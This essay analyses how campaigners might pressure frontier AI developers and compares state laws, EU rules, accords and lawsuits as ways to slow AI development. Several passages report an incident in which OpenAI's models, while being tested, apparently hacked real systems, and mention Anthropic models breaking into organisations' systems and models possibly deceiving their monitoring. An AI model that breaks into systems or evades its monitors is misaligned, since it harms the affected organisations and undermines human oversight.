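New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, so a safeguard at the leading developer is in place when they do. Rivals also watch the leader closely. They had their own reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first, and they could also copy a good method of containing models. Anti-sweatshop campaigners made a similar choice in the 1990s when they targeted Nike because it led its industry, although many competitors also relied on sweatshops (Amer and Bonardi, 2023, *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*).

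Press attention helps boycotts succeed, which is another reason to choose a leading developer. Brayden King's research found that the most successful boycotts typically focus press attention on a single high-profile company, according to Northwestern University. But King also suggested that companies might now do better to wait out a boycott, because activists target so many companies that each may soon drop out of the news.

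Amer and Bonardi examined how companies respond when activists attack someone else in their industry. A company that improves its record may suffer less damage in a later attack, but the improvement can also draw attention and make it a more attractive target. Which effect is larger depends on how the company compares with its peers. Amer and Bonardi predicted that only firms with middling environmental records would improve before being attacked themselves, and data on the 350 largest British companies supported this prediction. If AI developers behave similarly, pressing the leader would lead only its middling rivals to improve, not the most or least careful ones. But with between three and nine frontier developers, it is hard to say which ones are in the middle.

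The leading developer may change before a campaign achieves anything, because a leading AI model usually loses the top score within weeks. Major supermarkets, by contrast, can keep their position for years. The British animal welfare group Viva! demonstrated against Marks and Spencer over duck farming in 2004, and when it turned to Sainsbury's for its Christmas campaign in 2009, both were still major supermarkets. But OpenAI has held the top score most of the time since late 2024, so a campaign that chose OpenAI then and stayed with it would usually have been targeting the leader.

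The leader's incentives are a more serious problem. It may lose some customers if it adds a safeguard, but it could lose first place if it slows down. The leader also tends to be well funded, and King (2011) found in a study of corporate boycotts that spare resources help a company avoid market losses, although size makes it vulnerable to both those losses and bad press. Campaigners are therefore more likely to persuade the leader to add a safeguard than to accept a delay.

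### The developer furthest behind on safety

A developer that lags on safety has trouble calling a demand unreasonable when its competitors already meet it. Tyler Johnston said The Midas Project chose Cognition as its first large target because the company was making high-risk systems, was far behind on safety, and was too small to ignore a campaign. He expected that winning against a larger company would take more resources.

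Johnston's view of size fits Lenox and Eesley's argument about cash, but journalists have less reason to write about a small company that few readers know. Boycotts work largely through press coverage. The campaign against Cognition has won no clear victory, which is consistent with this, but a single campaign is weak evidence.

The main objection is that such a campaign can succeed without affecting frontier developers. Even a victory over Cognition would not have affected them. A campaign against a laggard that trains its own large models could matter more, because OpenAI and Google have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals don't adopt comparable ones. If campaigners brought xAI or Meta up to the leaders' standard, the leaders would lose that excuse for lowering it.

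A concession from a stubborn company may also spread further than one from a willing company. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford (2008) studied how health benefits for employees' unmarried partners, including same-sex partners, spread among Fortune 500 companies. They found that companies known for resisting activists were particularly influential when they adopted the benefits. They called this the Nixon-in-China effect, after the idea that only a president known for opposing communism could safely open relations with communist China. *Do women advance equity* (2016), a later study of such policies, explains that adoption by these companies signalled that the policy was no longer contentious.

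By this reasoning, a new safety rule at Meta would influence other companies more than the same rule at Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg has dismissed warnings of existential risk as irresponsible, so few people would attribute Meta's change to existing sympathy with the campaigners. However, controversy was a major reason companies held back from offering partner benefits, and offering them didn't lose customers to rivals. The effect should therefore be stronger for safety reports and testing than for a slowdown, where the obstacle is lost business.

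Stubborn companies can change, too. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists most often target the companies that have been most receptive to them and those that have been most resistant, and they tested this on 300 large firms over 15 years. Amer and Bonardi point to other research in which unresponsive companies became responsive after repeated attacks. That favours pressing one resistant company repeatedly over pressing several in turn, though a small group may run out of money before the company changes.

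### The developer that says it cares most

Companies with good reputations attract more boycotts. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) tested whether a responsible image protects a company from activists. Boycotts were more likely against companies that had better reputations and that had made more announcements about social responsibility in the previous six months, according to Sharon Gilad's 2013 review for Jotwell. King and McDonnell argue that a responsible image creates expectations, so people notice inconsistent behaviour more and the company suffers more for it. Activists also want the publicity that comes with a reputable target.

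Gilad notes that a company's reputation mainly reflects its profits and commercial success, so part of the result may simply mean that activists prefer successful companies. The finding about announcements is harder to explain that way.

Anthropic is the AI developer easiest to accuse of inconsistency, because it warns that AI could be catastrophic while building some of the most capable models. Many of its employees joined because they share the campaigners' concerns, and they have more influence over the company than protesters outside do. Bad press would probably be more useful against it than a boycott. King's 2011 study found that a high reputation at first protects a company from market losses, but makes it more vulnerable to damaging media coverage.

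Reputable companies respond to pressure, though not always in the way activists want. Mary-Hunter McDonnell compared companies' conduct in the six months before and after a boycott. After the boycott, companies increased public statements about their good works by as much as 12 percent, and those with higher reputations increased their charitable activity by as much as 30 percent, according to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*. An AI developer could similarly respond to a demand to slow down by giving a grant for safety research.

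Gilad worried that responsible companies would attract pressure and improve while irresponsible ones escaped it. The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar worry about AI in 2022, when he tried to explain why people concerned about AI safety so rarely confronted the companies. He compared the situation to oil executives and environmentalists belonging to the same community and going to the same parties.

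Much of his explanation was historical. People worried about AI safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had provided much of Anthropic's early funding. The companies employed safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Advocates also needed AI researchers to take up safety work, and feared that open hostility would turn the whole profession against them. Some still hoped the companies would cooperate on stopgap measures, or that Demis Hassabis would slow down as he got close to superintelligence.

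Alexander argued on strategic grounds that shaming AI companies would do the most harm to those most responsive to it. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a thirty-year delay might be worthwhile whoever built it first.

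The choice can be written as a simple condition. Suppose that handing the lead to a less careful developer raises the chance of catastrophe by g, and that each month of delay lowers it by s because safety research continues. If the handover delays the frontier by T months, it makes the world safer only when

sT > g

If each month of delay reduces the risk by one percentage point and the handover takes four months, the handover is worthwhile only if the new leader is less than four points more dangerous than the old one. When two developers are level, the handover takes almost no time, so almost any difference in care outweighs the delay.

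Alexander imagined a far longer gap between companies than there has been since. Stopping all three leaders would probably have delayed the frontier by less than two years. A campaign that stopped only Anthropic wouldn't have handed the lead to Meta, because OpenAI and Google were closer to it. Such campaigns are therefore less dangerous than Alexander feared, but they also achieve less.

Anthropic uses a version of this argument to justify its existence. It expects others to build powerful AI whether or not it takes part, and it thinks researchers can study some safety problems only on the strongest models. It also believes that a company with a leading product can set standards that competitors and governments will follow. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 and OpenAI's same-day promise to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators support this last point.

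Two protesters, Guido Reichstadter and Felix de Simone, reject Anthropic's argument. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop at once, whatever its rivals did, and de Simone objects to treating any of the racing companies as the good one. Alexander's history gives them some support. OpenAI's founders also meant to make AI safer, but he thinks they probably started a race with DeepMind. Anthropic's argument alone never gives a company a reason to stop, because it can always find a less careful rival. Michaël Trazzi's demand for a conditional pause avoids the dispute, because a company that promises one keeps its place in the race until the others stop too.

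### All the leading developers at once

The conditional pause treats the race as an assurance problem, in which every company would rather pause if the others do but none wants to pause alone. Suppose that a joint pause is worth G to a company, pausing alone costs it L, and carrying on is worth nothing either way. If it thinks the others will pause with probability q, it should pause when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means when

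q > L / (G + L)

If a company would lose ten times as much by pausing alone as it would gain from a joint pause, it has to be 91 percent sure the others will join before it pauses. A conditional pledge removes the risk of that loss, because the company pauses only if the others do. Any company that values a joint pause can sign, however little it trusts the others.

A company that doesn't want a pause can also sign the pledge, as a cheap way to look responsible. In the earlier estimate from Gan's model, a month's joint delay would cost Anthropic $2.5 billion, before counting any benefit from lower risk. If a company of that size saw a 1 percent chance that all its rivals would sign and stop, the expected cost of signing would be $25 million.

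Signatures are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to want or not want a joint pause. If 95 percent of willing companies and 80 percent of unwilling ones would sign, a signature raises the observer's estimate that the company is willing from 50 to only 54 percent. If the pledge were demanding enough that only 20 percent of unwilling companies would sign, but still 95 percent of willing ones, a signature would raise the estimate to 83 percent.

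Even so, no leading developer has signed. Hassabis's "I think so" and the Anthropic Institute's statement about what it expects the company would do carry even less risk, because neither is a promise. Perhaps executives think a signature would be riskier than this arithmetic suggests, since employees and investors might take it seriously and campaigners would quote it for years.

The pledge can't bind anyone until it names a trigger. If three companies each promise to pause when the other two do, all of them can keep training indefinitely without breaking their word. A stronger version would list the companies that have to sign and the work they must stop on the day the last one signs. If each company independently has an 80 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is about 51 percent for three companies but only 13 percent for nine. A pause limited to the three leaders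 would be easier to arrange, but it would last only until another company caught up.

Companies would also need verification, meaning that outsiders can see what the chips are doing and report whether training has stopped. Verification matters most if a company would secretly prefer to keep training while its rivals paused. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise to pause holds only if the others can catch a cheater. Verifying a pause would be a new job for the evaluators now working inside OpenAI.

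A deadline would require each company to sign or refuse. Until it passes, each can say it is waiting for the others. Afterwards, campaigners can name the one or two companies that refused and campaign against them instead of against all the companies.

Evidence about pressing several companies together is mixed. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* reports that companies are more likely to agree to a request when activists target several of them. It also reports that companies have been more responsive to groups with more money and to issues the public considers legitimate, and AI campaign groups have very little money. King's finding about boycotts suggests choosing a single famous target instead. Both findings can be true, since companies may be more willing to grant a request that others also receive, even if journalists find it easier to write about one company's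 wrongdoing.

Pressing every leading developer also weakens the threats that campaigners can make. A ChatGPT subscriber who is angry with OpenAI can easily switch to Claude, but a boycott of all the leading developers asks people to give up the best AI models. Similarly, a researcher who leaves one of these developers in protest could no longer go to another. Campaigners are left mainly with the threat of bad publicity, which the companies would share.

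### Matching the target to the demand

The table gives the most suitable target for four kinds of demand.

| Demand | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report or framework that competitors already publish | The developer furthest behind on safety | Competitors have shown that the demand is reasonable |
| Adopt a safeguard against a new danger | The most capable developer | The danger appears there first, and rivals can copy the solution |
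| Keep a promise, such as permanent access for outside evaluators | The developer that says it cares most | Its own statements and staff support the demand |
| Slow down | All the leading developers, through a conditional pause | No company has to give up its place to a rival |

The same company can fit more than one row. In late 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI at the frontier and made the strongest claims about being cautious, so campaigners could reasonably ask it for new safeguards and hold it to its pledge on evaluators. Asking it to slow down while its rivals continued would be the worst use of that pressure, because the delay would be short and a rival was ready to take its place.

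Because Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run to January, campaigners could ask for a smaller version of the conditional pause. They could ask OpenAI and Google to postpone their own next runs by six weeks, and ask Anthropic to add another six weeks if both agree before January. This request is specific about the companies, the work and the date, but it still lacks verification.

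## What can rules for every developer do that pressure on one cannot?

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all agreed to postpone their next training runs, any of them could still back out a week later. A binding rule would take that choice away. It would also apply to developers that no campaign had named, and it would stay in force after reporters and protesters had moved on. A company that broke it could face a fine or a court order as well as bad press.

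A rule that binds every developer also cuts D, the profit from taking over what another developer gives up, to nearly zero. This is part of why, in Gan's model, a common limit slows the frontier much more than one lab's restraint does.

California has turned part of one campaign victory into a rule. When OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism by departing staff in 2024, only its own contracts changed. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) now forbids every frontier developer to use a contract to stop employees who work on the risk of serious incidents from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The rule is narrower than OpenAI's concession because it covers only those employees and doesn't protect public criticism. But xAI and Meta have to obey it whether or not anyone campaigns against them.

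### Four laws for frontier developers

Three American states and the European Union have laws aimed at the most capable models. The state laws share much of their wording, and all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of their duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

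| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
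| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $3 million per violation | Disclosure statement in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

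SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company would recognise and reduce a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the dangers of models it uses internally.

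SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework contained a pledge to pause, breaking the pledge could bring a fine. But a company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it didn't require the company to keep the pledge.

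New York and Illinois go slightly further. The final text of RAISE, a New York State Senate bill (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the company only has to supply its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

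The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audits. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The company must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

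The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more power over a finished model. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ operations. It has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge.

### None of them sets a speed limit

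A developer could obey all four laws and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The state laws require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. An Illinois auditor who found serious violations would have to describe them and recommend improvements, but couldn't stop a training run. The Commission's power to withdraw a model might discourage a hasty release, but it doesn't limit research inside the company.

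Developers would find it easier to hold back together if they could see each other's unreleased work, but the required disclosures don't show it to them. SB 53 exempts the summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests, so only officials see them.

A rule that did limit pace would look quite different. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines four options from the AI Futures Project:

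- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all compute serving customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a delay, such as nine months, before a company may use a new model in its own AI research
- a cap on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk

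The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. By the earlier formula for arrival dates, all three labs in Gan's scenario would then take about 33 months instead of 18. To enforce the minimum shares, a regulator would need to know how each company divides its compute, which none of the state laws requires companies to report.

These rules also fail in different ways if safety research is less productive than expected. A fixed division of compute still produces the planned delay but ends with more dangerous models, while a risk cap keeps the danger fixed and lengthens the delay. Without new safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Closing that gap would take at least 17 months, even if all compute went to safety research. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes,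 no policy could meet the cap without a delay of more than a year.

No federal statute or treaty since October is known to limit how fast companies develop frontier models. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. The state laws include provisions for future federal rules. California and New York would let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required comparable risk assessments and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

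### Laws aimed at a few companies

These general laws are aimed at a few firms. The California legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that SB 315 covers. California and New York fine only large developers for breaking these rules, so a smaller frontier developer has some duties but faces no such fine for ignoring them.

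The revenue threshold matters more as training runs grow, because without it a law written for a few leading developers would gradually apply in full to many other companies. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies directly. They would choose which developers to regulate by a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of by the size of each model. They say that training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, and that many of the dangers come from the company's wider conduct, including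 how it protects its research secrets and uses its models internally. Financial regulators already supervise large banks as institutions, without waiting for a particular loan to look dangerous.

GPT-5 illustrates their point about compute. If Epoch AI's speculative estimates are right, OpenAI trained it with less than about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put the model with the highest score in August 2025 below the state threshold of 10²⁶, though above the European one. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above 10²⁶, but a law like SB 53 wouldn't have required it to publish a risk summary for GPT-5. A trigger based on the company rather than the model avoids this problem.

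The state laws combine regulation of models with regulation of companies. They cover companies that train a large model, but many of the duties concern the company's security, internal governance and treatment of staff. SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliated companies when measuring a developer's size, so a large corporation can't escape by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

Critics can object that thresholds let dangerous companies escape the rules. A start-up might build a very capable model cheaply and have little revenue until the following year. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024, he warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations.

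The objection is weaker for new dangers, since these tend to appear first at the leading companies. But open-weight models reach the leaders' earlier level within four to seven months, so the objection is stronger for dangers that spread. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need another law. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

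### Binding conditions on one company

Governments can also impose legal duties on a single developer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to reorganise its commercial business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with headquarters in California. In September 2025, they told OpenAI's board that the plan was subject to their review and urged it to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*.

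They let the plan proceed on 28 October 2025, subject to conditions. The nonprofit kept control of the new company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors. When deciding safety and security questions, those directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

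The committee's power to halt releases is stronger than any power to stop a product in the three state laws, and OpenAI can't simply delete it, as it could a promise in its safety framework. But the committee doesn't have to use this power, and it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. The attorneys general can't easily get the same terms from other developers, because they had leverage only while OpenAI needed their approval.

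On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about the danger, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from these practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and he also seeks $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

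OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. This objection has some merit. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts after the attack and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A judgment against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic, but it might still influence the company, since a court that had accepted the state's argument once could accept it again.

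If the court ordered heavy monitoring, OpenAI would lose some computing power and perhaps a few weeks of progress while rivals carried on. The effect on the frontier would be much the same as if protesters had won that change, except that OpenAI couldn't quietly reverse it.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers more companies but is not binding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, five of the nine developers listed at the start, signed it, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the four Chinese developers signed. The accord commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed, as Gan notes.

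Voluntary agreements sometimes become binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among those being supervised, and statutes made it binding only later. They see a similar path for AI, from publication to a contract that lets an outsider stop a system, and then to law. The accord could give companies practice with audits that a future law makes compulsory. It is less promising as a first step towards slower development, because the companies made no commitment on pace that a law could later enforce.

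### From bill to enforcement

Legislation takes time. California took almost two years to get a working law, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024. That bill would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Newsom vetoed it and then set up a working group to study the subject, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The next bill, SB 53, moved quickly by legislative standards. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), from the bill tracker Plural, shows that a senator introduced it on 7 January 2025 and that it became law on 29 September. Its main duties began the following January.

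New York legislators proposed the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the 22 months from proposal to effect, a frontier rising 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index gains about 26 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and the leading models of November 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

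Bills also lose their strongest provisions on the way:

- An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has none. California State Assembly staff also recorded a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- An earlier RAISE text barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains. It also required yearly audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law has neither.
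- New York cut its maximum penalties by nine tenths. The original act had allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.
- Illinois legislators postponed SB 315's effective date from 2027 to 2028, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported.

Some of these changes had a reasonable purpose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul said the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments also made it easier for companies to comply in several states at once. But they removed the ban on dangerous releases, which was the provision most likely to delay a model.

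The remaining penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A $1 million fine is slightly more than the estimated $0.8 million cost of a safety document, and a tiny fraction of the $230 million or more in revenue that a month's delay would cost. The European fines are much larger, since 3 percent of turnover is about $2 billion for a company with a full year of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Large companies also obey laws for other reasons, such as the cost of a court case and their standing with customers, so the state laws may work better than their small fines alone would.

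In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so none are imposed if that office is busy or unconvinced. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, but no penalty is known to have followed. Reports of Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI don't mention SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than frontier AI.

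SB 53 suggests two reasons for this choice. Its rules for developers provide only for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI works. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack isn't known to have caused any of these. The attack could still qualify if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, provided the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The legislature narrowed some of these categories before it passed the bill.

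The older laws may not produce large fines either. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents. If each were one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, though a court could count violations differently and the lost profits could be far larger. The report also describes a complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested any of the state's allegations.

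Foreign developers are the hardest to regulate. SB 53 isn't limited to companies based in California, but a state can do little to a Chinese developer with no staff or property there. The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A national speed limit would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Gan assumes that a leading country can delay by at most a year before its closest rival catches up, but the minimum compute shares described above would add about 15 months.

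Statutes can also be overridden or repealed. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In 2025, Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. Still, repealing a law is harder than removing a promise from a company's web page, because it takes a public vote.

The table compares the four approaches, using the record up to early December 2026.

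| | Coverage | Time to obtain | Durability | Enforceability | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on one firm | The target, and any rival that copies it | Days to months, when it works | Until the company changes its mind | Reputation, staff and customers | None shown, and a few months at most if one leader stopped |
| Legal conditions on one firm | That firm only | About ten months for OpenAI's restructuring | As long as the agreement or court order stands | An attorney general or court | None shown, though they could delay one firm's models |
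| Voluntary accord | The companies that sign | Weeks after the September calls to slow down | As long as the signatories find it useful | No penalties | None, since it sets no limit on speed |
| Statute | Every firm above the threshold that the government can reach | One to two years in the states, over four in the EU | Until legislators amend it or a higher law overrides it | Small fines in the states, large ones in the EU | None under present laws, but a limit on research could add a year or more |

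## Does pressure on companies help or hinder regulation?

Winning a concession from a company may make a law either less or more likely. If a developer publishes its safety tests or lets outside evaluators in, voters and legislators may decide that the problem is under control and lose interest in stricter rules. But the developer has also shown that it can afford the safeguard, and once it is paying for one, it has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay too.

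A company has more reason to support a law once it has voluntarily adopted the safeguard the law requires. Suppose complying would cost the company C, and binding its rivals would gain it S. Before it has conceded anything, it should support the law only if S is greater than C. After it has adopted the safeguard, most of C is already spent, so even a small S is enough. For example, OpenAI already monitors its own training runs, so a law requiring every developer to do the same would add little to its costs but would set its rivals back by several weeks of new chips.

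California's SB 53 shows how a concession can become law. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. It then made the frameworks mandatory. The companies could hardly call this impossible, since they had promised much the same thing in Seoul. But the law went little further than those promises. Voluntary disclosure made it easier to require disclosure, but it gave legislators no model for limiting how fast companies develop AI.

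### A waiting game between a firm and a regulator

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) models both effects as a game played over time between a firm, a group of activists and a regulator. While the firm is unregulated, it can regulate itself, the regulator can impose a rule, and the activists can start or end a boycott. A boycott hurts both the firm and the activists. Writing and enforcing a rule costs the regulator money, so the regulator would prefer the firm to regulate itself. The firm would most like to stay unregulated, but would rather regulate itself than have a rule imposed on it.

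Egorov and Harstad find that without an active regulator, a firm regulates itself only to prevent or end a boycott. Activists gain from being able to put pressure on the firm, and the firm loses. When a regulator is active, the firm instead regulates itself to forestall a public rule, which is good for the firm and bad for the activists.

A stripped-down version without a boycott shows why. Let b be the monthly benefit of having the firm regulated, K the regulator's cost of imposing a rule, and r the monthly discount rate. Complying costs the firm c a month either way, and a public rule costs it an extra L because it is less flexible. Neither side can be predictable. If the firm knew the regulator would act tomorrow, it would regulate itself today, and if the regulator knew the firm was about to do so, it would wait. Each therefore acts with some probability each month, just high enough to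 leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting:

chance that the firm regulates itself = b/K − r

chance that the regulator imposes a rule = c/L

The regulator gives up b by waiting a month, but it saves interest on K and may never have to pay K. The firm saves c by waiting, but risks paying L.

Suppose that b is $3 million, K is $30 million, r is 1 percent, c is $1 million and L is $20 million. Each month, the firm then has a 9 percent chance of regulating itself, and the regulator has a 5 percent chance of acting. It takes about seven months on average for either to happen, and the firm moves first in nearly two thirds of cases. If the firm could not regulate itself, the regulator would act at once, because the benefits far exceed $30 million. In a later version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad likewise conclude that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay.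 Activists who don't pay those costs experience the delay without benefiting from the savings.

According to Egorov and Harstad, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator, but makes public regulation more likely when there is an active one. Activists facing an active regulator therefore start and continue boycotts to bring about public regulation, and a concession from the firm may be the outcome they least want.

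AI developers face both situations at once. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so a campaigner in Washington who turns down a voluntary safeguard may get nothing. In California, New York and Illinois, where legislators have shown they will act, a voluntary safeguard could take the place of a stronger bill. Campaigners can avoid this by asking the company to support a particular law instead. The employees' letter of July 2026, which the companies endorsed, asked for something similar but named no bill.

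The model fits AI less well in one respect, because it treats self-regulation as final, whereas AI developers can withdraw their promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and Google dropped its principle against weapons work. Such promises are worse for activists than the model implies, because they can delay a law and then be withdrawn.

### How voters, activists and officials respond

The model assumes that a regulator will accept self-regulation as a substitute for a rule. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether real people do. They ran experiments to measure how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes.

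Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This worked even on activists, who might be expected to see through it. Malhotra explained in an account published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) that companies may do more than the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem themselves. He suggested that stock exchanges' automatic trading halts may have this effect.

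Malhotra and colleagues found that environmental programmes weakened demand for regulation most when every company in an industry joined. Getting every company to join is difficult in most industries, because each can leave the effort to its competitors and still benefit if the government doesn't regulate. It is easier in AI, where only three companies are at the frontier on a strict definition. All three signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. If officials respond to the accord as they did to the environmental programmes, it could weaken demand for a law that does set one.

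If only Anthropic makes a safety pledge, legislators have an obvious reason to act, since OpenAI and Google haven't made it. That reason disappears once all three make the pledge. This is most worrying for campaigners when the pledge is weak. If all three developers really did pause, a drop in support for legislation would matter less, at least while the pause lasted.

These experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a voluntary programme, not whether any legislature passed a weaker law. An official reading about one programme in a survey does not hear from lobbyists, journalists or opponents. The record in AI is also mixed. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024, and three American states still passed laws within about two years. Nobody can observe whether those laws would have been stricter without the commitments.

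### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

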